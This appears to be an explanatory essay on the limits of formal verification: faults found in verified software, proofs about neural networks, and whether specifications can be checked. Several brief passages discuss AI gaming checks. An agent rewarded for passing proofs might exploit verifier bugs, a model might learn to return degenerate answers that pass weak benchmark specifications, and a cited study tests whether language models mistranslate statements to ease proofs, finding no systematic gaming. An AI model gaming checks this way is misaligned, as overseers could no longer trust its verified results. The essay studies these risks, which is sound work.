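Claude's fuzzers also crashed lean-zip itself, in the part that reads ZIP file headers, which no theorem covered. When a header listed the contents as several exabytes, lean-zip tried to reserve that much memory and failed. The ordinary `unzip` program first compares the listed size with the file's real size. The blogger calls the fault a missing specification.

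Fonseca and colleagues found a requirement missing from IronFleet's specification, though the omission had not yet caused any harm. Suppose a client asks a server to add one to a counter, receives no answer and asks again. Most applications need the server to add one only once. IronFleet's code filtered out repeated requests, but its specification did not require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch off the filter, and the program still passed verification.

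IronFleet's developers confirmed the result but did not consider it a bug. They said they had known about the gap and that linearizability, the property they had set out to prove, does not require the system to execute each request exactly once. They added a comment to the code explaining this. Their reply is fair as an account of the theorem, but someone building a bank's ledger on IronFleet might not read the theorem closely enough to notice the gap.

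The remaining specification bug was simpler. A sample program for Chapar was supposed to check that whenever a post announces a photo, the photo is there. It checked the post a second time instead, so the check could never fail.

### The dispute over libcrux

Two companies have argued in public about faults of all three kinds in one product. Cryspen develops verification tools and libcrux, a cryptographic library it advertises as high assurance. In November 2025 the engineer Filippo Valsorda reported that libcrux produced different keys and signatures from the same input on different machines. GitLab's *libcrux-ml-dsa*, a page of security advisories, attributes the wrong results to an unverified substitute for a processor instruction some machines lack. The verified code relied on this substitute, so the fault was a false assumption.

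In February 2026 the security firm Symbolic Software criticized Cryspen's claims. The firm's *On the Promises of ‘High-Assurance’ Cryptography* (2026), since extended, lists five more defects in Cryspen's libraries. In one, a message counter returns to zero after about 4.3 billion messages, so nonces repeat. In another, a verified function correctly reports that a message is malformed, but the unverified code around it crashes in response. No proof relied on the faulty code in any of the five cases, so the fault in each was a missing requirement.

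Both firms have an interest in the outcome. Cryspen offers support for libcrux, according to Cryspen's *libcrux library*. Symbolic Software sells security audits and has released a competitor to hpke-rs, one of the libraries it criticised.

Bhargavan (2026), Cryspen's chief research scientist, replied a week later in *The strengths and limits of formal verification*. He took responsibility for the faulty substitute and stressed that libcrux was a pre-release library, only partly verified. He wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code" of libcrux. In his experience, bugs appear repeatedly in unverified stubs and wrappers, while large verified components stay free of them. HACL*, an older library with 245,000 lines of verified source, had needed corrections to its specifications twice in nine years.

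Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code* (2026) appeared the same day and reported three. Two were in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging keys that is meant to resist quantum computers. One step of ML-KEM expands a d-bit number y. The standard's formula and the one in Cryspen's specification were

standard: ⌊(3329·y + 2<sup>d−1</sup>) / 2<sup>d</sup>⌋

Cryspen: ⌊(3329·y + 1664) / 2<sup>d</sup>⌋

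The brackets ⌊ ⌋ mean rounding down, and adding half the divisor first rounds the result to the nearest whole number instead. Half of 2<sup>d</sup> is 2<sup>d−1</sup>, whereas 1664 is half of 3329, the divisor in a neighbouring formula. With d = 1 and y = 0, the standard gives 0 and Cryspen's specification gives 832. The other error was a missing conversion, which made the specification add polynomials written in two incompatible forms.

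In both cases the program was right and only the specification was wrong, so users got correct results. Symbolic Software somewhat overstates its case. It claims that the two formulas disagree on every input for all five values of d it lists, but with d = 11 they agree on 1,408 of the 2,048 inputs. It also claims that completed proofs would have shown the program correct against the wrong definition. But nobody could have completed those proofs, because the program computes something different from that definition, and anyone who tried would have discovered the error.

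According to Symbolic Software, nobody discovered it because the project's build system accepted the relevant proofs without checking them. The third bug, a lemma stating that certain 12-bit numbers, which range from 0 to 4,095, fit into a single bit, went unnoticed for the same reason. Its file was on a list of slow ones whose proofs the build skipped unless someone changed a setting, and Symbolic Software found no automated process that changed it. Cryspen's description of the library, which Rust Digger's *libcrux-ml-kem* (2024) reproduces, lists this part of the code as formally verified. Bhargavan had written that every change must pass re-verification of all the code, but if Symbolic Software read the build files correctly, the build did not re-check these proofs.

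None of the three findings shows a verified module computing a wrong result, so Bhargavan's statement about verified code still holds in a narrow sense, although it is hard to call a module verified if nobody has run its proof.

*Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), Symbolic Software's longer paper, counts 13 vulnerabilities in Cryspen's libraries, nine in unverified code and four in specifications and proofs. (Its latest version names CE Labs, a cryptographic engineering spin-off that Cryspen introduced in *Announcing CE Labs* (2026).) Three of the four are the bugs described above, and the fourth is a wrong description of multiplication in a signature scheme. Kobeissi calls this a specification, but proofs for some Intel processors apparently used it as an axiom, which would make it a false assumption.

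One of the nine bugs in unverified code, a mix-up in the order of bytes, caused decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. But the two projects differ in how well they document the limits of their proofs and in whether they run the proofs automatically.

### Errors in the checking tools

The false lemma counts as a tool error, because the build system reported success without doing the check. Fonseca and colleagues found something similar in IronFleet. Its build program stopped reading the verifier's messages at one that reported no errors, so it missed the next one, which reported that the prover had crashed. Any program then passed, including one that asserted "false". The prover crashed because the developers had packaged a 64-bit prover with 32-bit libraries. A third bug made the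 verifier report success when a user interrupted it.

These three bugs were all outside the part of a tool that does the reasoning, but testers have found deeper errors in other tools. Donaldson's group tested commercial programs that engineers use to check that a chip design matches a description in a C-like language. The group generated pairs that were equivalent by construction. When a checker reported that a pair didn't match, its output often showed the wrong value behind the mismatch, and the testers could then have it try to prove that the design produced this value. It often succeeded, and so proved something false. In April 2026, Symbolic Software's *The Verification Facade* alleged structural gaps in hax, which Cryspen uses to translate programs into a form that a proof checker can read. A fault in hax could affect every proof that depends on the translation.

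Donaldson nevertheless doubts that bugs in verification tools are very dangerous in practice. An argument from Fonseca and colleagues supports him. A tool's bug lets a faulty program pass only if it hides that program's particular bug, and two independent mistakes seldom match. They add that it matters more whether the tools are correct if the programmer is an adversary, who can look for a match on purpose. An AI agent rewarded for every proof that passes might find one without any malice. A mistake in the specification can let a faulty program pass without a matching bug in the tool, and Donaldson points out that a proof checker cannot catch it.

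### How hard did anyone look?

| Software | False assumption | Wrong or missing requirement | Tool error |
|---|---|---|---|
| IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar | 11 | 2 | 3 |
| CompCert, leaving out its crashes | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| lean-zip | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cryspen's libraries, from Kobeissi's 13 | 3 | 9 | 1 |

The last row is partly a judgement. For instance, it counts the byte-order bug as a false assumption, although the bug could be a missing requirement.

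None of these searches found a verified component that gave a wrong result where its theorem and assumptions applied. This suggests that proofs work where people apply them, but how strongly depends on how likely each search was to find such a fault. CompCert provides the best evidence, because Yang and colleagues designed Csmith mainly to find bugs in the middle part of compilers, where CompCert had its proofs, and the same tests found such bugs in every other compiler they tested.

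The 106 million fuzzing runs on lean-zip tested Lean more than they tested the proof that decompression reverses compression. The fuzzers looked mostly for crashes and memory faults, and Lean prevents most memory faults in any program, with or without theorems. Even the ZIP reader, which had no theorems, had no memory fault of its own.

Fonseca and colleagues examined a year of bug reports for four widely used, unverified distributed systems. They found 12 protocol bugs, at least one in each system, and none in the verified prototypes. They warn against comparing the counts directly, because the unverified systems have many more features and users. The 12 protocol bugs made up about 2% of the 555 reports in the sample. Another 390 reports involved storage and management tools, and nobody had verified comparable features in the prototypes. Proving the protocol correct would have prevented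 some serious bugs but not most of those reported.

The table also reflects where people searched. Fonseca and colleagues excluded the operating system, the hardware and the core of the verifier, so their results can't show that the shim layer is riskier than those parts. Symbolic Software concentrated on the specifications and on the boundary between Cryspen's proofs and the surrounding code. The searches cover a handful of projects, several of them prototypes or pre-release software. Nobody chose these projects to be representative, so the proportion of faults found in each place is a poor guide to other verified systems.

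The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found suggest where to start testing. The code containing them was typically only a few hundred lines per component, and tests aimed at such code and at the tools could detect 13 of the 16. Those tests were possible because the rules for networks and disks are known. For example, UDP may duplicate a packet, and a disk may fail halfway through writing. A robot's shim layer would include its cameras and the software that interprets the images, and there is no comparable list of all the ways a camera image can mislead.

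## What do proofs about neural networks leave open?

The software that interprets a robot's camera images is usually a neural network. People who verify a compiler can say what it should do, even if they make mistakes in writing that down. Nobody knows how to write down what a network that reads handwritten digits should do, because no one has a formula that picks out every image people would read as a 3.

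In his slides *Verification and Validation of AI Software*, Norvig describes computer science as doing the right thing efficiently "when you can define what that means", and AI as doing it when you don't know what to do. He compares two spelling correctors. One uses rules such as "i before e except after c" and needs over 2,000 lines of code for each language. The other learns from text and needs 21 lines in all. The shorter one is easier to write partly because nobody has to state the rules of spelling, but that also leaves no rules to prove it correct against.

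### Local robustness

A neural network turns a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel, into a score for each possible label, and its output is the label with the best score. It computes the scores through layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, which are set during training, and adds up the results. In a widely used kind of node, the ReLU, a negative sum becomes 0 and a positive sum stays the same.

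Since researchers can't state which label is right for every image, they often prove that the label stays the same when the image changes slightly. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define a property of this kind, local robustness. A network f is locally robust at an input x₀, up to a distance ε, if

f(x) = f(x₀) for every x with ‖x − x₀‖<sub>∞</sub> ≤ ε

Distance here is the largest change in any single input value, so every pixel of an image may change by up to ε at once. φ is the assumption that the input lies within ε of x₀, and ψ is the requirement that the network gives the input the same label as x₀.

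Neither φ nor ψ specifies what the image shows, so a network that labels every image "3" is locally robust everywhere. Researchers therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly, with a proof that the label stays the same within ε. The proofs apply only near those test images. Katz and colleagues defined a global version of robustness that covers all inputs at once, but could prove it only for small networks.

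A tiny network can show how a verifier works. Its input x lies between −1 and 1, one ReLU node receives x, another receives −x, and the output is their sum. The output is therefore the absolute value of x, which is never more than 1. To prove that the output stays below 1.5, a simple verifier first computes bounds for each node separately. Each node lies between 0 and 1, so this only shows that the sum lies between 0 and 2, which is too loose a bound. The verifier can then split the problem into two cases. If x is at least 0, the second node is 0 and the sum is at most 1. The same reasoning works if x is at most 0.

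A verifier may have to check 2<sup>n</sup> cases for a network with n ReLU nodes. Katz and colleagues showed that verifying properties of such networks is NP-complete, so there is probably no method that is fast on every network. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) notes that verifiers for large networks usually give up some completeness. If these verifiers report that a property holds, it does hold within their model of the network, but they sometimes reach no verdict.

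### When a small change makes a different digit

*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) showed that local robustness can be the wrong requirement. It uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits with pixel values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Other researchers had built a classifier with a certified accuracy of 87% at ε = 0.4, meaning that each pixel can change by up to 0.4. A black pixel can then become medium grey and a white one can fade to 0.6, which is often enough to draw a different digit.

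Tramèr and colleagues altered images within this limit in two ways. For 100 random test images, a program found the most similar image of a different digit, allowing for small shifts and rotations, and used it to alter the original. For another 50, one of the researchers edited the pixels by hand. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and untouched digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of them agreed on a new label.

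| Images altered by up to 0.4 | People agreed on a different digit | Classifier agreed with people |
|---|---|---|
| 100 altered by the program | 37% | 63% |
| 50 altered by hand | 88% | 12% |

The classifier kept the original label on 96% of the program's images, so it was as stable as certified. About 13% of test images have no certificate, which may account for some of the disagreements, but only about 13 of the 37 on the program's images and six or seven of the 44 on the handmade ones.

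For the remaining images, φ was true because they were within the certified distance, and ψ was true because the label stayed the same. This resembles the case where the vacuum robot removes an earring from a dirty square. One could also blame the false assumption, which nobody had put in φ, that a change of less than ε never turns one digit into another.

A smaller ε reduces the problem. At ε = 0.3, the program changed people's answers on 21% of images. But training for robustness seems to make this kind of error more common. On the images where the program succeeded at ε = 0.4, an ordinary network agreed with people 51% of the time, while five networks designed to be robust agreed between 8% and 27%.

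An ideal measure of distance would always put two images of the same digit closer together than two images of different digits. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a measure is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. With it, we could read any image by keeping one example of each digit and choosing the nearest, so anyone able to write the ideal φ would no longer need the network.

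For colour photographs, researchers can certify only much smaller changes. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report on networks trained with recent methods to be easy to certify. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, the best has a certified accuracy of 66% at ε = 2/255 and 35% at 8/255. Changes this small should seldom alter what people see, though Tramèr and colleagues cite a case in which a change of 16/255 made a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. The requirement is more sensible at these distances, but the theorem covers a much smaller range of changes. Fog or a slightly different camera angle could easily change many pixels by more than 8/255.

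### Rounding

φ also includes an assumption about the machine. Verifiers typically treat the network as a function on the real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which have a limited number of digits, and round after every operation.

A computer that keeps three digits gets 100 if it adds 100 + 0.4 + 0.4 from left to right, because it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which it rounds to 101. The order of the additions varies between programs and between processors, and it can decide which label a network chooses when two have nearly equal scores. A proof that assumes exact arithmetic can miss this, just as the proof of Bentley's binary search assumed unlimited integers that the machine did not have.

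Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used rounding error to attack MIPVerify, a verifier meant to either prove robustness or find a counterexample. They dimmed an image that MIPVerify had reported as robust until it could only just be verified as robust. They then found the image within ε of the dimmed one that came closest to getting a different label, and made random changes of at most 0.0000002 to its pixels until rounding error changed its label.

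The test used 32 images from each of two collections and five ways of running the same network on ordinary processors and graphics chips. In 82 of the 320 cases, it found an image that the network mislabelled although MIPVerify had reported that no such image existed. The rate depended heavily on the implementation. For CIFAR-10, the test found such mislabelled images in 25 of 32 cases with one fast method for graphics chips, and in six with another method.

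An ordinary photograph would rarely fall so close to the boundary by chance, so these failures matter mostly where an attacker can choose the input. The dimmed starting images were also somewhat artificial, but *Getting a-Round Guarantees* (2022) found mislabelled images within the certified distance of unaltered test images.

Verifying with a slightly larger ε leaves a margin, but Jia and Rinard point out that this guarantees nothing, because nobody has shown how large the margin must be. A verifier can include rounding errors in its bounds, but the result then holds only for particular ways of running the network. Developers can also restrict the network to coarse values, so that rounding to the nearest permitted value removes the error.

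Ladner and colleagues report that earlier editions of their competition accepted counterexamples that broke the stated limits slightly, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly and specify which software runs the network. They acknowledge that very close to a boundary, the verdict still depends on numerical details of that software.

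### From one decision to a whole encounter

Some networks, such as those built for ACAS Xu, have requirements that people can state. ACAS Xu is the version of the collision-avoidance system ACAS X that tells unmanned aircraft how to turn. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation and stored it in a table of over two gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. Researchers then trained 45 small networks to imitate the table in less than three megabytes. Each network takes the distance and direction of the intruding aircraft, its heading and both aircraft's speeds. It scores five possible pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" and a weak or strong turn to either side. The previous advice and the time until the aircraft reach the same height determine which network to use.

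Katz and colleagues checked ten properties of these networks. They proved for 42 networks that the output is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with an intruder directly ahead. Another property failed on one network, whose output differed from the table, and the developers planned to retrain it. A third property was that "clear of conflict" should never get the worst score when the intruder is distant and much slower. It failed on 35 networks, but the failures were later judged acceptable because the networks are biased towards repeating their previous advice, so the verifier had exposed a fault in the requirement.

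None of these theorems shows that two aircraft stay apart. Suppose an intruder is directly ahead and the output alternates every second between "strong left" and "strong right". The output is never "clear of conflict", so the proved property holds at each step. But a strong turn is 3 degrees per second, so the aircraft never points more than 3 degrees away from its original course and keeps flying almost straight at the intruder. This is unlikely because the networks tend to repeat their previous output, but the theorem doesn't rule it out.

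In Zave and Jackson's terms, the property belongs to S, the machine's specification, and the safe distance between the aircraft belongs to R, the requirement. Proving R from S requires assumptions about the sensors that supply the five inputs, how soon the aircraft turns (the ACAS X theorem makes a similar assumption about pilots), and what the intruder does. The proof also has to cover the whole sequence of decisions, because each one affects the next situation and which network is used next. Katz and colleagues left this to future work.

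*Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) proved safety over whole encounters for two simplified systems that its authors had modelled on early versions of ACAS X. For ACAS Xu, *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that no proof yet covered every starting position. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) worked backwards from collisions to the situations that could lead to them. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with the system's advice, ideal manoeuvres and an intruder flying straight, and still found the early prototype unsafe. They analysed an approximation in which positions and speeds take only certain values, but the favourable assumptions strengthen the result, as they did for ACAS X. The result also concerns the networks that researchers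 had been using as a test case for proofs since 2017.

One way to cover repeated decisions is to find a set of safe states that the system never leaves. If every state in the set leads to another state in the set, a proof about a single step covers any number of steps. The 2026 competition included nine control tasks of this kind, each with a state described by two to six numbers. Their developers built the physics into the network itself so that standard verifiers could handle the tasks. In a separate benchmark about a small drone, the physics is a second network trained to imitate the drone's motion. The proof then assumes that the imitation is accurate, which the verifier cannot check.

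Cameras are harder to include, because φ must describe what the camera might see. In one 2026 benchmark, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway. A second network replaces the camera and generates images from the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers for everything else that could vary. This makes φ short enough to write, but the theorem covers only scenes that the image generator can produce.

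### What verifiers could handle in 2026

The best verifier in the competition, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the regular track, or 94%. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and refuted it in the other 1,182. The second-best, vibecheck, settled 3,108. Its developers built it in about two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, an AI programming tool. The field is also growing. In 2025, eight teams competed on 16 regular sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 edition had 13 tools and 24 sets.

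| Network | Parameters | Property |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers for nine simple systems | 1,000–4,000 | The system stays within a safe set of states |
| ACAS Xu, each network | 13,000 | The advice suits the situation |
| Vision transformers for small photographs | 68,000–76,000 | Local robustness at ε = 1/255 |
| Predictors for a power grid | 4,000–680,000 | The predicted settings break physical limits only slightly |
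| Classifiers for small photographs in 100 or 200 classes | 2.5–3.8 million | Local robustness |
| VGG16, a classifier for larger photographs | 138 million | The label stays the same when some or all pixels change |

Verifiers handled 94% of the test problems, but that doesn't mean they can handle 94% of the networks people use. A set of problems enters the regular track only if at least half the participants vote for it. Nearly a third of the problems (1,080) concern networks with about 4,000 parameters. The vision transformers use the same basic design as language models, but their makers cut them down to two or three layers so that verifiers could handle them, and the reduced models label only about 60% of photographs correctly. VGG16 is far larger but contributes just 18 problems.

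A proof about a neural network depends on the verifier being correct, but eight of the 13 tools gave at least one wrong answer or failed to back up a claimed counterexample, including the winner, which did so once. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check.

### Language models and agents

Language models are hard to verify partly because they have so many possible inputs. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) considers proving a property for all texts up to a given length. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), there are about 10<sup>47</sup> texts of ten tokens. A verifier that can only submit texts and read the answers may have to try them all. One that examines the weights could do better, just as image verifiers cover infinitely many images without trying each one. The paper proposes restricting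 the inputs to a set with a simple description, such as texts that follow a fixed pattern. A proof about such a set is feasible but doesn't cover most of what users might type.

Of the competition's problem sets, safeNLP comes closest to language models. It concerns filters for chatbots, including one that has to recognise when a user is asking whether the chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. The developers generated misspelled and reworded versions of a question and drew the smallest box around the resulting points. The verifiers' task is to prove that a small network accepts every point in the box. Here φ is the condition that the user's question falls inside a box, and it fails if someone words the question in a way that the developers did not foresee. The box may also contain sentences that mean something else, as with the altered digits.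 Even if the filter recognises the question, the chatbot may still not answer it honestly.

Researchers have started to work on language models. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* applies CORA, one of the competition's tools, to them. CORA takes a set of inputs to a network and computes a set that contains every output those inputs could produce. Ladner and colleagues also cite 2026 work on large GPT models by the developers of NeuralSAT, another competitor.

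In a proof about an agent built on a language model, ψ would concern what happens to files, accounts and people over a long series of actions, and φ would have to describe how all of these respond. None of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe is like this. Dennis and colleagues proved that an agent decides correctly given its beliefs, but such a proof requires the beliefs to be explicit statements, and a language model doesn't store them that way.

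It is much easier to prove things about the ordinary code around the model than about the model itself, for instance that the code never carries out a delete command without the user's approval. This guarantee holds whatever the model outputs, so the verifier can ignore the network. But the agent could still destroy a file by overwriting it with a blank one.

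## Can a specification be proved right?

A developer who learns that an agent can destroy a file by overwriting it can add overwriting to the forbidden actions and prove that the code obeys the new rule. The proof will not show that the new rule forbids everything it should.

Russell and colleagues argue that no proof can straightforwardly show this, because "desirable" has no formal definition of its own.

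### Why another definition doesn't settle it

Suppose somebody supplies a definition, D. For the vacuum robot, D might require that the floor is clean and that the robot has removed nothing but dirt. We cannot prove that the two-square requirement ψ implies D, because the robot that took the earring satisfied ψ but not D. The designer learns from the failed proof that ψ is too weak, and can strengthen it until it implies D.

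But D is itself a specification, and someone has to judge whether it is right. For example, it doesn't forbid the robot from shutting the family out of the room. To prove that D is desirable, we would need a further definition, which would itself need to be proved right, so the last definition in the chain is always unproved.

This argument shows that the last step is a judgement, which can be well or badly informed. D may still be right, and people may have good reasons for accepting it. One could avoid the judgement by defining "desirable" as D, but then a proof of D would no longer show whether the family will like the robot.

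### The moon over Greenland

On 5 October 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles heading for the United States. The people who assessed the threat didn't believe it, because the system was new, international tensions were not particularly high, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York. The radar had picked up its own signals reflected from the rising moon, a possibility the designers had not allowed for.

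The system that raised the false alarm had not been proved correct, but the computer scientist and philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), saw no reason to think that a proof would have revealed the problem. Designers start from a simplified picture of the world, which Smith calls a model, and write both the program and the specification in terms of it. If the model includes missiles but no moon, the specification can require an alarm for every strong echo, and a proof will show that the program meets that requirement. The proof compares the program only with the specification, and Smith pointed out that no theory existed for comparing the model with the world. He wanted computer scientists to call the result "relative consistency" instead of "correctness".

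Smith also asked whose intentions a program should fulfil. In his example, the people want peace. The president thinks that requires a strong defence, and the defence department thinks that requires nuclear weapons. Several steps later, a technician has to write a program that responds to the difference between a two-volt and a four-volt signal. A proof can show that the program distinguishes the two signals, but whether this helps to keep the peace depends on a series of judgements, each made by someone who saw only part of the problem.

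Practitioners had noticed the limitation before Smith. *Letter to the Editor* (1979) distinguishes errors in a program from errors in its specification, and reports that its writer, who had ten years' experience with statistical software, could not recall a single case in which a proof would have been useful. Nancy Leveson, a specialist in software safety, later wrote that "virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements", in a column quoted by the blogger egdaylight. Smith's argument does not need so strong a claim, because a proof of relative consistency would not rule out such accidents even if they were rare.

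The philosopher James Fetzer (1988) made a different objection in *Program verification*. He argued that we can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but not about a program, which he regarded as a causal model of that structure. He concluded that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance was "not even a theoretical possibility". One of the letters in reply, *Editorial Process Verification*, accused him of misrepresenting the field, arguing that verification was never meant to provide an absolute guarantee.

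Both sides can accept a theorem of the form "if φ then ψ", provided φ includes the assumption that the machine works as described. Fetzer's objection is mainly about that assumption. The regress of definitions would remain even if every machine worked perfectly.

### Is a specification easier to check than a program?

*Judge the Spec, Not the Proof* (2026) argues for reducing what people have to judge in mathematics. Once an argument is formal, software can check every step, so people only have to judge whether the formal statement expresses what they meant.

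The statement can be very short. Slides by Lean (2026), the project behind the programming language, show a four-line theorem about an AI-written version of the compression library zlib. Like the main theorem about lean-zip, it establishes that compressing and then decompressing any data within a size limit returns the original data.

The theorem's four lines are easier to read than their omissions are to notice. A "compressor" and "decompressor" that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy the theorem, because it doesn't require the compressed data to be smaller or to be in a format that other programs can open. The library also passed zlib's test suite, which should have exposed a program that only copies its input, so in this case the tests probably cover part of what the theorem omits.

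Specifications are not always short, either, because people also have to read the definitions that a theorem depends on. Donaldson puts CompCert, the verified C compiler, at about 6,000 lines and the descriptions of the programming languages involved at about 4,000. A reader who trusts the proof can skip the languages used only inside the compiler, but still has to check the descriptions of C and the processor's instructions.

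Writing a specification may be harder than reading one. Russell and colleagues report a common observation that correct specifications can be harder to write than correct code. Donaldson quotes Hall's claim in *Seven Myths of Formal Methods* that "the mathematics for specification is easy", and replies that he has found it more challenging than that.

The difficulty seems to depend on whether somebody has already defined the task mathematically. Donaldson is currently working to verify the software that runs language models for users. That software has an unusually clean specification, because the next word or word fragment is a precisely defined function of the model's weights and the preceding text. A proof would show that the software computes this function correctly, but not that the resulting text is true or harmless, which nobody has defined mathematically.

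### What it takes to specify sorting

Sorting a list of whole numbers is among the simplest tasks to specify. A first specification might require only that the output is in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, since an empty list has no two items in the wrong order.

Adding "the output contains the same items" rules out the empty list, except when the input is also empty. But the phrase is ambiguous. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the output 1, 3 could be read as containing the same items. A precise version requires each number to appear as many times in the output as in the input. The table shows which outputs different specifications accept for this input.

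| Specification | Empty list | 1, 3 | 1, 3, 3 | 1, 3, 3, 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| In order, and every input number appears in the output | rejects | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| In order, and every number appears equally often in both | rejects | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| The same, but each item must be larger than the one before | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

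The first two specifications are too weak, because they accept outputs that nobody wants. The last is too strong, because it uses "less than" where it should have "less than or equal to". That single error makes it reject the right answer for any list with repeated numbers, so no program can satisfy it for such a list.

People usually notice early when a specification is too strong, because a correct program fails to verify and somebody has to find out why. Verification doesn't reveal that a specification is too weak, because correct programs still pass, along with some faulty ones.

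Repairing a weak specification can make it too strong. Smith's example is a program that must split a number C into two factors, A and B, so that A × B = C. Given 14, the program returns 1 and 14. The programmer forbids 1 as a factor, and a new version returns −1 and −14. The programmer could then require both factors to be greater than 1, but no program can do this when C is 13, so the specification also needs the assumption that C is not prime.

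Outside mathematics, it is harder to tell when a specification is complete. Smith imagines a contract that requires a refrigerator to keep its inside between 3 and 6 degrees. A cold plastic bag would meet this requirement, and so might a machine that throws objects at whoever opens the door. Yet a working refrigerator would violate the contract if its owner unplugged it or left a toaster running inside. The contract requires too little of the refrigerator and lacks assumptions about how people will use it. Human readers fill such gaps with common sense, which a proof checker does not have.

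### Testing a specification

Although nobody can prove a specification right, people can test it and sometimes show that it is wrong. Yueyang Feng and Sergey (2026), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Property-Based Testing for Validating Formal Specifications*, use example inputs for which the intended output is known. They divide a specification into a precondition, pre, which is an assumption about the input, and a postcondition, post, which is a requirement relating the output to the input. For an input i with intended output o, they check three things:

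- pre(i) is true, so the specification covers this input.
- post(i, o) is true, so the specification accepts the intended output. If not, it is too strong.
- post(i, o′) is false for every other output o′. If not, it is too weak.

The last check covers infinitely many outputs, so a program can only try some of them. Random outputs rarely help. In one of the tasks Feng and Sergey tested, the output is a binary number with "db" at each end, which a random generator would almost never produce. They therefore make small changes to the intended output, such as adding 1 to a number or inserting an extra item. Changing one character of the intended output "db0db" gave "db/db", which the specification also accepted. The specification converted each character to a digit by subtracting the code for "0", and in Lean a subtraction that would go below zero gives zero, so "/" was treated as 0.

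For sorting, they show a specification of the kind a language model might write and explain that it is too weak because it allows extra items. The printed formula has a second fault, which they don't mention. It compares the counts only for items after the first, so for the input 3, 1, 2 it would accept the output 1, 2. This may be only a slip in the example, but it shows how easily a short formula can differ from the English sentence beside it. Their method would find the fault as soon as it deleted an item from the intended output.

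The last check doesn't suit tasks with several right answers. If a program may return the factors of 14 in either order, the specification should accept both 2, 7 and 7, 2.

Testers can also alter the program instead of its output. In *SWE-Proof*, Ma, Mikek and colleagues (2026) took programs they had proved correct, changed one operator at a time, and tried to verify each altered program. If an altered program still passes verification, the specification may be too weak to detect the change. They also required that the original faulty code fail verification, since a specification that accepts the bug is no use for repairing it.

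Another method is to have a second person write the specification independently and then compare the two. For sorting, one person might require that the output be in order and contain each item as many times as the input does, while the other might require whatever merge sort, a standard sorting method, returns. These specifications agree on every list of whole numbers but can differ on employee records sorted by age, because merge sort normally keeps people of the same age in their original order, while the first specification allows any order among them. The writers then have to decide whether that order matters, which neither had considered. Feng and Sergey advise against specifications that prescribe a method, but one can still be useful for comparison.

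Each of these methods depends on what people already had in mind, whether an example, a working program or another person's understanding of the task. If two engineers had both forgotten about the moon, comparing their specifications would not have revealed the omission.

### Faults in published specifications

Feng and Sergey tried their method on two collections of Lean programming tasks that researchers use to evaluate AI systems. *Verina* (2025) has 189 tasks selected and prepared by hand, and CLEVER is similar. The method found specifications that were too weak in 13 of 188 Verina tasks and 18 of 104 CLEVER tasks, or about 10% overall. Both collections' developers acknowledged the faults, and Verina's corrected nearly all of theirs.

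In one task, a program has to find the last position of a number in a sorted list and return −1 if the number isn't there. The specification stated what must be true if the result was −1 and what must be true if it was 0 or more. It set no condition for −2, so a program could return −2 for every input and pass.

The true share of weak specifications may well be higher than 10%, because the method finds only those that accept some slightly altered output. Feng and Sergey describe the specifications as human-written and already vetted, so people make such mistakes too. These mistakes matter more as people rely more on these collections. *AI coding benchmarks need proofs not just tests* argues that benchmarks for AI programmers should require proofs, and an AI system trained to pass such a benchmark could learn to return −2.

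### When a language model does the translation

Autoformalisation is the machine translation of ordinary language into formal statements. When one AI system writes both the formal statement and its proof, it could make the proof easier by mistranslating the original. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, looked for this behaviour in OpenAI's GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1.

Kim and colleagues used 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. It could also answer that neither could be proved. They counted a wrong translation as gaming only if it allowed a proof that a faithful translation would not have allowed.

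Kim and colleagues found no systematic gaming when the models translated and proved in a single pass. In one version of the experiment, they ran each problem twice, telling the model to prove the answer "true" in one run and "false" in the other. A faithful translation should allow at most one of these proofs, unless the premises contradict each other. The models mostly reported failure when told to prove the wrong answer. A hint that a literal translation might not be enough changed this only slightly.

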